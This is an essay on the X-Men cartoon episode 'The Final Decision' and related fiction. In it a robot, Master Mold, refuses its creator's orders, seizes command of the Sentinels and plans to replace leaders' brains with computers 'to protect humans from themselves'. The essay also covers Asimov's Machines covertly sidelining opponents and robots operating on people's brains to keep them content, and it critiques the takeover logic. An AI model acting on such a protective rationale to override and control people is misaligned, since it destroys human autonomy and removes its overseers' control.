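# Master Mold's revolt in "The Final Decision" (X-Men: The Animated Series, 1993)

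## The series, the Sentinels and what happens in the episode

"The Final Decision" is the thirteenth episode and first-season finale of *X-Men: The Animated Series*, an American cartoon based on Marvel's superhero comics. Fox first aired it on 27 March 1993, in its Fox Kids block of children's programmes. The villain is Master Mold, a thinking machine whose makers wanted protection from mutants. Master Mold observes that mutants are human, concludes that humans need protection from themselves, and sets out to rule everyone.

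In the X-Men stories, mutants are people born with a genetic difference that gives them unusual powers, which tend to appear at puberty. Much of the public fears them, and the series treats them as a persecuted minority. The X-Men are a team of mutants who protect the public, including the people who hate them. Larry Houston, who directed all 76 episodes, said in Marvel's *The Making of 'X-Men'* (2020) that the laser beams and explosions were there for the younger children, and that the persecution was subtext for viewers who came back to the reruns when they were older.

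Professor Charles Xavier, a telepath, leads the X-Men and hopes that mutants and other humans can live together in peace. Magneto, his former friend, can move metal. He expects a war and intends the mutants to win it. He saw executions as a boy, and ComicsAlliance's *The X-Men Episode Guide 1×13* credits the finale's script with making clear that he survived the Holocaust, though the script never names it. Senator Robert Kelly, a presidential candidate, is the mutants' chief opponent in American politics. Henry Peter Gyrich, a federal security official who wants mutants under control, works with the inventor Bolivar Trask. Trask invented the Sentinels, giant robots that hunt mutants and capture or kill them.

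### Thirteen episodes and no promise of more

The first season tells one continuous story. Sidney Iwanter, then a Fox Kids executive, says in *'X-Men' at 25*, an oral history from The Hollywood Reporter, that nobody had attempted serialized storytelling on such a scale in Saturday-morning cartoons. Serialization was also risky, because one late episode could delay all the others. Fox showed the pilot as a preview on 31 October 1992, but problems with the animation delayed the regular run until January.

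Eric Lewald, who ran the show, and the writer Mark Edward Edens had laid out 26 stories, knowing they could count on only 13. Lewald told Joshua Sky in *X-Men*, an anniversary interview, that the company let the whole creative team go in September, before the pilot had aired. Its members had contracts to finish 13 episodes and by then were working on other shows. The finale looks like the work of people who did not expect to come back. It closes nearly every storyline the season opened and sets up a new villain only in its last few seconds.

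The Sentinels connected those thirteen episodes, partly for a practical reason. Lewald told Sky that on a children's show "we couldn't even scratch actual people", whereas robots were easy to animate and the heroes could smash as many as they liked. Houston likewise told Marvel that Wolverine, the X-Man with metal claws, would have had nothing to do without Sentinels to cut up. The robots also suited the show's theme. By Lewald's account, the writers chose to set the X-Men against intolerant people more often than against evil mutants, and every Sentinel exists because an intolerant person ordered it.

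### The Sentinels before the finale

In the two-part pilot, "Night of the Sentinels", a teenager named Jubilee is discovering her powers when her foster parents report her to the authorities. A Sentinel comes for her in a shopping mall. The X-Men rescue her and raid Gyrich's agency to destroy its files on mutants. The team loses two members in the raid, as Sentinels apparently kill Morph and the government imprisons Beast. The X-Men then burn down the factory where Trask has been stockpiling robots, but Trask and Gyrich escape.

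They start again in Genosha, an island state that advertises itself as a haven for mutants and enslaves the ones who come. Master Mold first appears there, in the episode "Slave Island". According to the fan wiki Fandom, Trask presents it to Gyrich and the Genoshan leadership as a giant Sentinel that produces other Sentinels. It needs more electricity than the island's grid can supply, so captive mutants in power-suppressing collars are building a dam to run it. Nothing in Fandom's synopsis suggests disobedience at this stage. When a mercenary attacks the factory, Master Mold manufactures a Sentinel to stop him. Then Storm, the X-Man who controls the weather, breaks the dam. Master Mold tries to escape the flood but cannot, because it is plugged into the building.

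"Days of Future Past", again in two parts, shows where this may lead. Bishop travels back from 2055, when Sentinels rule. Johnson (2023), in *X-Men*, a rewatch of the season for the site Comic Book Herald, points out that by then they imprison mutants and non-mutants alike. In Bishop's history, a mutant assassinated Kelly, an influential politician. The government responded by expanding the Sentinel programme, and the machines ended up in charge. The X-Men save Kelly, but Bishop goes home to find his world just as bad, so something else must have caused it. Meanwhile, Kelly has vanished, and Xavier notices that a magnetic field has stopped his watch.

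### The finale

Anti-mutant riots break out in dozens of cities over Senator Kelly's kidnapping. Magneto is holding Kelly on a derelict oil tanker, where he tells him that they agree about the coming war and that Kelly's death will start it. Before Magneto can kill him, a Sentinel tears the roof off. Magneto boasts that no robot can resist his magnetism, but the Sentinel replies that it is made of plastic. He fights back with pieces of the ship, but more Sentinels arrive, bury him in the wreckage and fly off with Kelly. The X-Men find Magneto badly hurt and take him home to treat him.

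Up to this point the Sentinels have done what Trask wanted. They bring Kelly to an abandoned mine, where Trask shows him a rebuilt Master Mold producing new robots. In return for the rescue, Trask wants the Sentinels put in charge of dealing with mutants. The fan wiki TV Tropes describes this as a request for presidential authorization, which Kelly may soon be in a position to give. Kelly agrees immediately.

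Trask then orders a newly built Sentinel to take Senator Kelly home, and it refuses. He assumes that it is defective and reports the fault to Master Mold. Master Mold replies that the Sentinel is working properly and that all the Sentinels now follow Master Mold's orders. It intends to replace Kelly's brain with a computer, and then do the same to the world's other leaders. "It will be a vast improvement," it tells them, while Kelly protests that he is a United States senator.

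Viewers learn of the takeover well before they hear any reason for it, and they see no struggle for control. Trask discovers he has lost command of his machines when he gives a trivial order. By then he has been living underground with thousands of them for some time.

The X-Men do not know where the mine is. Gambit, who makes objects explode by charging them with energy, saw the head of the Sentinel programme while he was a prisoner on Genosha. Xavier therefore searches Gambit's memories and recognizes the man as Gyrich. The team goes to Washington to seize him.

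The recaps differ on what happens there. ComicsAlliance says the X-Men set out to kidnap Gyrich and end up rescuing him from a "robotic assailant". TV Tropes calls him the target of an assassination but does not name the attacker. The fan database UncannyXmen, whose page *X-Men* has the fullest synopsis, mentions no attack. It says Gyrich is trying frantically to reach Trask, senses that something is wrong, and runs from the X-Men until Wolverine jumps on him from the Lincoln monument. Most likely, a Sentinel attacks Gyrich, and the X-Men drive it off and then chase him down. UncannyXmen's omission is only weak evidence against this, since its synopsis also leaves out that the new Sentinels are plastic. None of the three explains why the robot attacked. If it came to kill Gyrich, he faced worse treatment than the politicians, whose bodies Master Mold planned to keep in office.

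While the X-Men are questioning Gyrich, Trask, the inventor of the Sentinels, calls Gyrich's communicator. He says that Master Mold is holding him prisoner and asks for help, which only mutants are in a position to give. Gyrich grudgingly tells the X-Men where to go and warns them that Trask has already built thousands of robots.

Back at the X-Men's mansion, Gambit calls the mission suicide. Magneto, in bandages, agrees and tells Xavier that peace between mutants and normal humans is a foolish dream. Cyclops, the field leader, answers that if they abandon Kelly there will be no future worth living for. One by one, the X-Men get up and board their jet, the Blackbird.

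At the mine, Storm, Rogue and Jubilee draw the Sentinels out while four others slip in underground. The robots soon overwhelm the group on the surface and shoot down the Blackbird with Xavier at the controls, but Magneto, who has followed them after all, stops the falling jet in mid-air.

Below, Trask pleads with Master Mold, reminding it that he created the Sentinels to protect humans from mutants. Master Mold answers that this is not logical, because mutants are humans. It says it must therefore protect humans from themselves, and Trask can only stammer in reply.

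The events of the episode fit a plan to rule much better than a plan to exterminate, though some accounts describe extermination. Johnson has Master Mold declare that mutants are the future of humanity and that humanity must therefore be eradicated, and Pop Geeks' *Master Mold* describes a quest to eliminate humans and mutants alike. But a machine that wanted everyone dead would have little reason to put a computer in a senator's head, and Prime Video's *X-Men* listing describes the scheme as a way for Sentinels to control the world. Master Mold also passes up an easy chance to kill in this scene. When Cyclops and Jean Grey, the team's telekinetic, burst in to free the prisoners, it only stuns Cyclops, explaining, "I do not need to destroy, because I do not fear."

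Trask stops Master Mold for a while by turning a laser on a propane tank. Master Mold shouts his name, and the chamber explodes. Jean and Cyclops get Kelly out, and Cyclops goes back for Wolverine and Gambit, who are standing on a heap of broken Sentinels. The remaining Sentinels on the surface have abandoned a battle they could have won, because Master Mold is in danger. They fly back into the mine, and the explosion destroys them too.

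Master Mold survives and breaks out through the top of the mountain, claiming to be indestructible. Xavier has already packed the Blackbird with explosives. With Magneto's force field around the jet, he flies it at Master Mold and ejects just before impact. The blast blows Master Mold apart. Magneto tells Xavier that they are even, then leaves.

Kelly returns to his campaign with a changed view of mutants. He says at a press conference that they are human beings, and that controlling those who abuse their powers is no excuse for oppressing those who use them for good. He helps Beast get a pardon, and Beast leaves prison. Cyclops proposes to Jean at a picnic and she accepts, while Mister Sinister watches them.

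Trask seems to die in the propane explosion. Not Blog X's *X-MEN Episode Thirteen* (2012) calls it a "vague death scene" and notes that he turns up in a later episode without explanation. According to Fandom's *Bolivar Trask (Earth 92131)*, he and Gyrich had gone into hiding after the fiasco, and Sentinels kidnapped them to witness Master Mold's return. Xavier's jet had left Master Mold's head intact, according to Pop Geeks, and the head hoped to upload its program into Xavier's brain. Morph, whom the Sentinels had only seemed to kill in the pilot, put a spike through the head.

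### The writing credit and the makers' comments

ComicsAlliance and Not Blog X both name Mark Edward Edens as the writer of "The Final Decision", as do most other listings. UncannyXmen instead credits Robert N. Skir and Marty Isenberg. They wrote the second part of "Days of Future Past", which aired a week earlier and leads straight into the finale, so their names were probably carried over from that episode's entry. Edens is the safer attribution. He also wrote "Slave Island", which introduced Master Mold. David Fox voiced both Master Mold and the ordinary Sentinels.

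There is very little evidence of what Edens meant by the rebellion. Eric Lewald, his wife Julia, who wrote the first part of "Days of Future Past", and Houston have all talked at length about making the show. Their interviews with Sky, Marvel and The Hollywood Reporter cover censors, budgets, casting and merchandising, but not Master Mold. When the Lewalds chose stories to discuss for the comics site AIPT, they picked the pilot, an episode about religious faith and a later time-travel story, and they referred to Edens only as head writer. Eric Lewald's remarks to Sky about robots and intolerant people explain why the season needed Sentinels, but not why the biggest one should turn on its makers by correcting their logic, when an ordinary malfunction would have served the plot just as well.

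## Master Mold's argument, premise by premise

When Trask pleads that he created the Sentinels to protect humans from mutants, Master Mold replies, "That is not logical. Mutants are humans." This is TV Tropes' version; *X-Men*, the UncannyXmen synopsis, has only the second sentence. Andrew Bloom, reviewing the episode on the viewers' site Trakt in 2023, quotes the next line as "Now, I must protect humans from themselves", which other recaps paraphrase. All these quotations come from viewers' recaps, not a script, so the wording may be slightly off, but the recaps agree on the substance.

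Add the plan for Kelly's brain, which Master Mold announced earlier in the episode, and the whole argument runs like this:

1. Protect humans from mutants.
2. Mutants are humans.
3. So protect humans from humans.
4. Protecting humans requires controlling them.
5. Controlling them requires replacing their leaders' brains with computers.

Trask supplies the first step, the task Master Mold's makers gave it. Master Mold states the next two steps. In the recaps, it never argues for the last two, so viewers have to infer them from its plans.

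### What changes if mutants are human

Step 2 is plainly true within the story. Trask's order sets "humans" against "mutants" as though nobody could be both. That is a presupposition, something taken for granted but not stated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "presupposition failure" for cases where a presupposition is false.

Philosophers disagree about how much damage a failed presupposition does. Rumfitt (1998), in *Presupposition*, describes a view that goes back to P. F. Strawson, on which a statement with a false presupposition is neither true nor false. If Kepler never existed, for example, "Kepler died in misery" would be neither. Orders are never true or false, but they can fail in a similar way. A servant told to polish the present King of France's crown can neither obey nor disobey. If Trask's mandate is like that, it is empty, and a machine that noticed this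 would have no order to carry out.

A false presupposition doesn't always prevent us from judging the rest of a sentence. *Presupposition and Empty Names*, a set of notes from MIT, contrasts "The King of France is bald" with "My friend went for a drive last week with the King of France". The second sentence seems simply false, and not just because France has no king. Stephen Yablo, in *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, broadly accepts Kai von Fintel's explanation that such sentences are wrong about the world in two ways, one of which has nothing to do with the missing king.

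Much of Trask's order to protect humans from mutants also still seems to make sense. Some mutants do attack people, and Magneto was about to kill a senator. Protecting people from him makes sense whether or not he is human, just as it makes sense to protect the public from burglars, who are members of the public. Master Mold therefore overstates its case when it calls the order illogical. Its discovery that mutants are human should change whom it protects, so a Sentinel that accepted this would guard Jubilee instead of hunting her.

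### From mutants to everyone

Step 3 replaces "mutants" with "humans" because mutants are humans. The replacement works only if the two groups are identical, and most humans are not mutants. Someone who hires a pest controller to get rid of wasps has not asked him to get rid of all insects. The first two steps imply only that the machine should protect humans from certain humans, the mutants it was already hunting. To go further, it has to add a new premise, that other people can be dangerous as well. The premise is true, but a lot depends on how the machine interprets it. "Protect humans from humans" could mean guarding people against the dangerous few or guarding everyone against everyone.

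A hypothetical town shows how much these differ. It has 1,000 people, 10 of them mutants. Two of the mutants are violent, and so are 20 of the other 990 residents.

| Reading of the mandate | Whom the machine treats as a threat | Number | Harmless people among them | Violent people it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trask's | Every mutant | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| Modest correction | Every violent person | 22 | 0 | 0 |
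| Master Mold's | Everyone | 1,000 | 978 | 0 |

In the example town, a mutant is about ten times as likely to be violent as anyone else, which supports Trask's fears more than the series does. His robots would still seize eight harmless people and ignore 20 of the 22 violent ones.

The example is also generous to the modest correction, which gets a perfect score only because the machine is told who is violent, whereas a real guardian would have to guess. This uncertainty is probably the best defence of Master Mold's reading, since guarding against the 22 known cases is not enough if any of the 1,000 might turn violent tomorrow. But that is an argument for keeping a lookout or having a police force, and a poor one for treating 978 harmless people as the enemy.

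In *The original sin of cognition* (2017), the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie points out that people readily accept sentences such as "sharks attack bathers", although very few sharks do. They also accept that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, although under 1% do, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophy Tag* (2015). People generalize from a tiny minority to the whole kind when the minority does something frightening, and Leslie argues that this helps explain a class of social prejudices. Trask generalizes in this way about mutants. Master Mold then widens the group to include everyone and makes the same mistake on weaker evidence. In the invented town, 20% of the group Trask condemns are violent, compared with 2.2% of the group Master Mold condemns.

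Jennifer Saul, another philosopher, thinks it's a mistake to single out sentences of this form in the fight against prejudice, because many closely related ways of talking about social groups cause trouble too. Master Mold illustrates her point fairly well. Someone could have told it, carefully and truthfully, that some humans are dangerous, and it could still have decided to take charge of all of them.

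### Control, and the senator's brain

The last two steps need premises that Trask never states: that safety outweighs freedom, that the machine may choose its own means, and that a person with a computer for a brain still counts as protected.

Trask comes close to supplying the premise about safety. He built robots that seize people who have done nothing wrong, and he asked Kelly to put those robots in charge of mutants. He had already decided that other people's safety mattered more than mutants' freedom. Once Master Mold puts mutants and other humans in one category, it would be equally logical to give mutants the freedom everyone else had or to give everyone else the treatment Trask had planned for mutants. According to Marvel Database, a fan wiki, Master Mold decides that humans and mutants are the same and that, as a result, "both need to be controlled".

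Paternalism is controlling people for their own supposed good. Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, argues that it is controversial because it combines a benevolent end with coercive means. The paternalist, in Suber's account, advances people's health or safety by limiting their liberty, and assumes that he can decide more wisely than they can. According to Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a paternalist interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without that person's consent, and does so only because he believes it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their good.

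Master Mold meets the conditions about liberty and consent, since Kelly is a prisoner and objects. The condition about motive is harder, because "from themselves" is ambiguous. It can mean protecting each person from his own mistakes, which is paternalism, or protecting people from one another, which is ordinary policing. In a passage reproduced in Pomona College's *Paternalism* (2012), John Stuart Mill says that society may use power over an unwilling member only to stop him from hurting others, and that his own good, physical or moral, is never reason enough. Under Mill's rule, Master Mold could restrain the 22 violent people in the invented town, but not take over the lives of the other 978.

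Kelly is a more awkward case, because he has just agreed to hand mutants over to the Sentinels, and removing him might prevent harm to others. But that would justify stopping Kelly, not operating on every other world leader, and Master Mold already has him locked up in a mine.

Even committed paternalists usually want something much milder than the operation. Dworkin takes up Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist stops him only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and lets him cross if he does. A hard paternalist may hold him back anyway. Dworkin also distinguishes people who would interfere only with someone's choice of means from people who would interfere with his ends, because ends can be mistaken or irrational. Master Mold goes further than all of them, since it plans to remove the brain Kelly forms his ends with rather than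 correct or block those ends.

The objection to Master Mold holds even if a good life consists only of health and a long lifespan, because somebody still has to be there to live it. It doesn't depend on the stronger view, held by some philosophers, that nobody can make a person better off by overriding his autonomy. If Kelly does not survive the operation as a person, Master Mold will have killed one of the humans it claims to protect and kept his body in office. The machine could reply that it is sacrificing a few leaders to protect billions of other people. But then it is using the leaders rather than acting for their good, so its treatment of them no longer meets Dworkin's definition of paternalism. Master Mold says the computer "will be a vast improvement", but doesn't make clear whether it expects to improve the senator or the government.

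A defender might also argue that paternalism is legitimate where all of us would agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motives. Dworkin thinks this might justify compulsory seat belts, because people know they give too little weight to future benefits. It might even justify a robot police force, but it is hard to imagine facts that would persuade people to consent to being led by computers in disguise.

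The plan is also a poor way to gain control. ComicsAlliance points out that a secret coup should not begin with thirty-foot robots smashing through walls to carry off politicians, because people will ask questions when the politicians return.

### What else it could have done

Having found a flaw in its mandate, Master Mold had at least these choices:

- It could have stopped, and kept the Sentinels idle until somebody sorted the problem out.
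- It could have asked Trask what he meant.
- It could have dropped the mandate as empty, as Strawson's view suggests.

Stopping would have left the public without protection from someone like Magneto, which a machine with this mandate might count as a failure. But stopping would have been easy to undo, unlike brain surgery. Dropping the mandate would lose the sensible part along with the mistake.

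The easiest option for Master Mold was to ask Trask what he meant, since Trask was right there. Trask would very likely have said that by "humans" he meant people without the mutation, and that one sentence could have repaired the flaw that leaves him stammering. "Protect non-mutants from mutants" contains no contradiction or false presupposition, but it is exactly as cruel as what he had in mind, so asking would not necessarily have produced a kinder machine.

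By then, though, Master Mold was no longer taking instructions. Geeksbury's *TV REVIEW* quotes it telling Trask about the disobedient Sentinel, "It is not defective. I am giving the orders now." TV Tropes describes the machine as merely following its programming, whereas Not Blog X calls the brain replacements the Sentinels' "new programming". Not Blog X's phrase suits the last two steps better, because the recaps contain no sign that Trask told Master Mold to govern.

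### How good the reviewers think the logic is

Reviewers disagree sharply about the argument, partly because they are judging different parts of it. ComicsAlliance judges the whole argument, from the mandate to the takeover, and calls it "pretty tenuous logic". Geeksbury calls the logic "impeccable", mainly because mutants are human, though it also accepts that a machine with this purpose would decide to save humans from themselves. It dismisses the brain plan as silly and out of place in a series about equality and discrimination. Bloom loves the discovery that mutants are human, but finds the leap to protecting humans from themselves "a bit of a stretch" and calls the computer brains "pretty far out". He also compares the leap to *I, Robot*, Isaac Asimov's book of robot stories.

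Bloom is closest to right. He and Geeksbury both like step 2 and object to the brain plan, so they disagree mainly over step 3. There Geeksbury accepts a conclusion about "everyone", when Master Mold's argument supports one only about "the dangerous ones". Geeksbury sensibly guesses that the writers used the brain plan because killing the world's leaders may have been too much for a children's show. If so, they may have chosen step 5 to suit the broadcaster, and it is a mistake to look very hard for its logic.

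### A rebuke to prejudice?

Most of these reviewers enjoy the scene as a comment on bigotry. TV Tropes lists it among cases of villains undone by their own devices, since Trask built the machine out of a bigoted fear of mutants. ComicsAlliance, which also finds an echo of Hitler's "Final Solution" in the episode's title, is delighted that even a robot made for genocide can't logically justify racism. Bloom likes the idea that men build a tool to enforce their bigotry, but the tool realizes their prejudices are based on a falsehood.

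This seems right as a judgement on Trask. He has spent the season hunting people on the assumption that they are a different kind of thing, and he has no answer when his own machine denies it. It works less well as a general account of prejudice, because many bigots know that the people they persecute are human. And if the facts were enough to cure bigotry, the discovery should have made Master Mold kinder than Trask. Instead, it treats mutants and non-mutants equally by extending to everyone the control that Trask had planned for mutants.

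The anti-prejudice reading still works if this is a warning that a machine made to oppress one group will not stop at that group. Xavier seems to see it that way. Geeksbury reports that he calls Master Mold "everything that's wrong with humanity", which blames the people who built it. A less flattering possibility is that a robot that wants to rule the world gives bigots and their victims a common enemy, so the heroes can win without anyone settling the original quarrel. The franchise later reused the device. ComicsXF's *X-Men ’97’s ‘Tolerance Is Extinction Part 3’ ends a season* (2024), a review of the sequel series' finale, describes the villain Bastion's decision to turn his Sentinels on humanity as the old "kill them to save them from themselves" business.

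Bloom thinks Kelly changes his mind because mutants save his life twice. He quotes Kelly as saying, "Now I know a good mutant from a bad one", and calls that its own form of prejudice. In the invented town, Kelly would now treat only the two violent mutants as threats. That is a great improvement on Trask's 10 and Master Mold's 1,000, but Kelly still thinks only mutants need sorting into good and bad.

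## Other stories in which protectors decide to rule

The Sentinels turned on Bolivar Trask in their first comic, in 1965, nearly thirty years before Mark Edward Edens wrote "The Final Decision". Guardians had also taken charge of the people in their care in earlier stories.

An order to protect people can be interpreted in different ways, depending on the means (what the machine may do), the group (who needs protecting, and from whom) and the scope (how much of life, or of the world, the job covers). Master Mold interprets all three broadly, planning to protect all people from one another by operating on their brains, in every country at once. Most protectors in similar stories interpret only some of the three this broadly.

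| Story | What the makers ordered | What the machines stretched |
|---|---|---|
| *The X-Men* #14–16 (1965–66) | Guard mankind against mutants | Means: they decide to rule mankind |
| *The X-Men* #57–59 (1969) | Destroy mutants, protect humans | Group: their own master turns out to be a mutant. Means: they attack the sun |
| "Days of Future Past" (1981) | Eliminate the mutant menace | Means and scope: they take over North America |
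| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Serve and obey people, and guard them from harm | Scope: almost everything counts as harm |
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Let no human being come to harm | Group: humanity comes before any one person |

### Trask's first Sentinels

Stan Lee wrote *The X-Men* #14–16, working with artist Jack Kirby. Trask is an anthropologist here, and he warns the press that hidden mutants are plotting to conquer the human race. The newspapers illustrate his warning with pictures of super-powered freaks and human slaves. Alarmed, Professor Xavier asks to debate him on television. According to *X-Men (1st series) #14*, a fan site's synopsis, Xavier argues that mutants are people with unusual abilities, not a different race, and that anybody's child could be one. The families watching at home are angry at being called ignorant.

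Trask answers by bringing a Sentinel into the studio. He calls Xavier a dangerous mutant who ought to be locked up, not knowing that Xavier really is a mutant, and the robot grabs him. Trask then orders the Sentinels to demonstrate their weapons. They refuse, destroy his microphone, stun him, and announce that Sentinels are superior and destined to command. As in the cartoon, he learns that he has lost control when he gives a minor order.

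The robots still intend to guard mankind, as they were built to do, but have concluded that they can do it best by ruling. Their announcement sounds like plain arrogance, and Marvel's *The First Time the X-Men Fought the Sentinels* (2019) describes it more or less that way. The comic also offers a more mundane explanation, that an anthropologist made a mistake in programming robot brains. The cartoon rules this out, since Master Mold denies that the disobedient Sentinel is defective.

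Master Mold first appears in *X-Men* #15. Its job is to keep people safe, but according to Fandom's *X-Men* synopsis, it threatens to destroy half of the United States unless Trask pledges allegiance to it, and then demands an army of Sentinels. Trask says he would rather die than betray the human race, and he dies in #16. *X-Men #14-16* (2010), a post on a blog about comics of the period, recounts how Master Mold forces him to make more robots until he rebels and destroys it. The explosion also destroys the fortress, and according to the X-Men Wiki, the X-Men barely escape in time.

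The cartoon kept the comic's revolt, captive inventor and explosion, along with the robots' dependence on their leader. In the comic, a Sentinel topples over because a crystal is blocking Master Mold's transmissions. In the cartoon, the Sentinels abandon a winning battle because Master Mold is in danger. Trask looks worse in the cartoon. The explosion he sets off only delays Master Mold, and Xavier has to blow the machine apart with the Blackbird. Trask survives, and Senator Kelly has the change of heart instead.

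The 1965 Sentinels never question whom they are guarding mankind against. According to Fandom, they plan to take over humanity in order to protect it from the mutant menace, so they still accept Trask's division between humans and mutants when they revolt. Xavier attacks that division on television, but hardly anyone listens. In the cartoon, Master Mold in effect makes Xavier's argument.

### Whether an earlier Sentinel said it

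It's hard to be sure the cartoon was the first story to do this. TV Tropes' *X-Men* page on the Sentinels says, without naming an issue, that when they go wrong they often declare it illogical to protect humans from mutants. Their reason is that "humans are mutants", since every human has a unique genetic code. No Sentinel makes this point in the synopses of the 1965, 1969 or 1981 stories. The line may well be Edens' own, but Marvel published plenty of other Sentinel comics before 1993, and one of them could contain it.

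"Humans are mutants" is also a different claim from "mutants are humans", and it would serve Master Mold's purposes better. Master Mold's own claim, that mutants are humans, gives it no case against people who aren't mutants. If every human is a mutant, an order to protect humans from mutants is an order to protect humans from humans. But this argument counts anyone with their own genetic code as a mutant, whereas the mutants Trask feared were people who can knock down buildings.

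### A master who turns out to be a mutant

*The X-Men* #57–59 (1969) also depends on who counts as human, but its Sentinels reach the opposite conclusion from Master Mold. Trask's son Larry has sent a new generation of them after the world's mutants, not knowing that he is one himself. He can see the future, and after he foresaw his mother's death, his father gave him a medallion that suppresses this power and hides him from the Sentinels' scanners.

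According to Fandom, the medallion comes off by accident and the Sentinels stop obeying him, but they keep carrying out the last order he gave while they thought he was human, to capture and destroy all the remaining mutants.

At this point, Larry's Sentinels are applying his own distinction between humans and mutants without reinterpreting it, and he is a mutant. He loses control because they are certain that mutants aren't human, whereas his father, Bolivar Trask, loses control in the cartoon because his machine decides that they are. Correcting the Sentinels' view of mutants would have saved Larry, but Master Mold already considers mutants human when it turns on Bolivar.

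One of the Sentinels blasts Judge Chalmers, a human associate of Larry's who has turned against the killing. The Sentinels then start giving him first aid because they are programmed to protect humans. Chalmers tells Cyclops that the only way to beat them is with logic. Cyclops suggests to them that the most efficient way to achieve their goal would be to eliminate whatever causes mutants. In Fandom's synopsis, he doesn't mention the sun. The Sentinels decide that the sun is the cause and fly off together to destroy it.

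This is a much worse argument than Master Mold's. Putting out the sun would eliminate mutants, but it would also kill the humans the robots were ordered to protect, and none of the Sentinels notices. Cyclops was also taking quite a risk, since a robot looking for the source of mutants might just as easily have decided it was their parents.

One of the robots, Sentinel No. 2, later came close to doing that. It survived the trip to the sun, slightly melted, and returned in 1972 in the writer Roy Thomas's last storyline for *The Avengers*. TV Tropes describes the robot's plan as sterilizing mankind, letting it die out, and then recreating it in a more pliable form. The other Sentinels eventually destroyed No. 2 because the sun's radiation had made it a mutant.

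### "Days of Future Past"

The 1981 story by Chris Claremont and John Byrne has the bleakest outcome of the three comics. It begins in 2013, with Sentinels ruling North America and most mutants dead. The surviving X-Men send the mind of their teammate Kate Pryde back into her teenage body in 1980 to prevent Senator Kelly's murder, which led to this future.

Graphic Policy's *days of future past*, which includes an essay on mutant laws in the comics, describes the events between the murder and the Sentinels' takeover. An anti-mutant candidate won the presidency and a Mutant Control Act passed, but the Supreme Court struck it down. The president then sent Sentinels to hunt mutants, and they decided that the way to do it was to conquer everybody.

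In Kate's account, the Sentinels received an open-ended programme with "fatally broad parameters". The comic blames the people who wrote the order, which makes it the most explicit of the Sentinel stories about what went wrong. Controlling a country makes it much easier to eliminate the mutants there, so Sentinels given that task with no limits on their methods have a reason to take over, whether or not mutants are human. *Days of Future Then* (Osvaldo and Eric G., 2014) describes Sentinels that run every aspect of human life and have killed most of the superheroes who might stop them, mutant or not.

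The regime labels people H for human, A for anomalous human or M for mutant. The A's are ordinary people who might pass on mutant genes, and the Sentinels forbid them to have children. Like Master Mold, these Sentinels recognize that the line between humans and mutants is blurred, but they add a category, whereas Master Mold drops the distinction. Both approaches put people without powers under the robots' control.

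A street gang attacks Kate early in the story. In a follow-up essay, *Days of Future Now* (2014), Eric G. writes that these men hate the Sentinels but hate mutants more, and blame mutants for the effects of the government's own policy. This suggests that shared oppression would not cure prejudice like Trask's. The cartoon is more optimistic, because Kelly reforms.

The Sentinels' plan to expand beyond North America is also about to get their human subjects killed, because Europe and the Soviet Union will respond with a nuclear attack on the whole continent. Back in 1980, Kate saves Kelly, but the government secretly orders Sentinels anyway, from an industrialist who is himself a mutant. Eric G. points out that the robots had already turned on their creator at least once by then.

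### Williamson's humanoids

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1947, robots built to protect people end up ruling them, though nobody in the story is a bigot like Trask. An inventor named Sledge, horrified by a war that his own discoveries made possible, builds the humanoid robots to prevent another. Their directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". It covers everybody from the start and contains no false assumption for the robots to discover.

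The humanoids take over anyway. Almost anything a person does might hurt him, so they do the driving, the cooking and any task that involves a sharp edge. The directive requires them to obey, but they refuse any order they consider dangerous, which rules out much of ordinary life. Compared with Trask's mandate, Sledge's directive covers the right group but still sets no limit on what protecting them can involve.

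The humanoids also count unhappiness as harm, and they treat it with brain surgery. Sledge tries and fails to destroy the machine that controls them. They operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful, believing he only imagined inventing them. Underhill, the story's main character, sees the result and hurries to assure them that he is perfectly happy.

No other story here comes as close to Master Mold's plan for Kelly. The humanoids are much more sincere, though. They are paternalists in the full sense because they operate to make the patient content, while Master Mold mainly wants to control a senator. Their position is also harder to argue against, because Sledge really does feel better after his operation.

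### Asimov and the Zeroth Law

Isaac Asimov's robots follow Three Laws, the first of which forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, computers called the Machines manage the world's economy, but small errors have begun to appear, such as a steel company producing too much and a canal falling behind schedule. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, concludes that the Machines are making these errors deliberately. The people who suffer from the errors have links to a movement against the Machines, and the Machines are quietly easing them out of positions of influence.

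Calvin explains that the Machines have extended the First Law from individual humans to humanity as a whole. They believe humanity would be worse off without them, so they protect themselves for its sake and accept a little harm to a few individuals. They take control far more competently than Master Mold does. Nobody but Calvin works out what is happening, the victims lose little more than their jobs, and she thinks the result may be wonderful.

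Asimov named the principle the Zeroth Law in *Robots and Empire* (1985). It forbids a robot to harm humanity or to let humanity come to harm, and it outranks the other three laws. A robot named Giskard acts on it by allowing a plot that will slowly make the Earth radioactive, because he believes this will push people to settle the galaxy. His uncertainty about whether he is right destroys his brain. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), his friend Daneel admits that the law has been very hard to apply, because a robot can judge whether it has injured a person, but humanity is an abstraction.

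TV Tropes calls what Master Mold and other intelligent Sentinels do a "Zeroth Law Rebellion". The label fits the brain operations if Master Mold thinks that everyone else's safety justifies losing a few leaders. It fits the words "protect humans from themselves" less well, because they don't set humanity above individual people. Sledge's humanoids in "With Folded Hands" would agree with those words, and they look after people one at a time. That story is a closer match than *I, Robot*, which Andrew Bloom thought of in his review of the episode.

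There is no evidence that Edens or Eric Lewald, who ran the show, had either writer in mind, and they hardly needed to, since the 1965 comic already had the revolt and the name Trask. The idea was old even then. The post *X-Men #14-16* calls rebelling robots possibly the biggest cliché in the superhero comics of the time, and mentions *Magnus, Robot Fighter*, a whole series built on it. A reader's comment below the post traces the theme back to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and Ambrose Bierce's story "Moxon's Master".

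### Master Mold after 1993

When Master Mold's head comes back for Xavier's brain, in the fourth-season episode "Courage", Pop Geeks mentions no wish to protect anybody.

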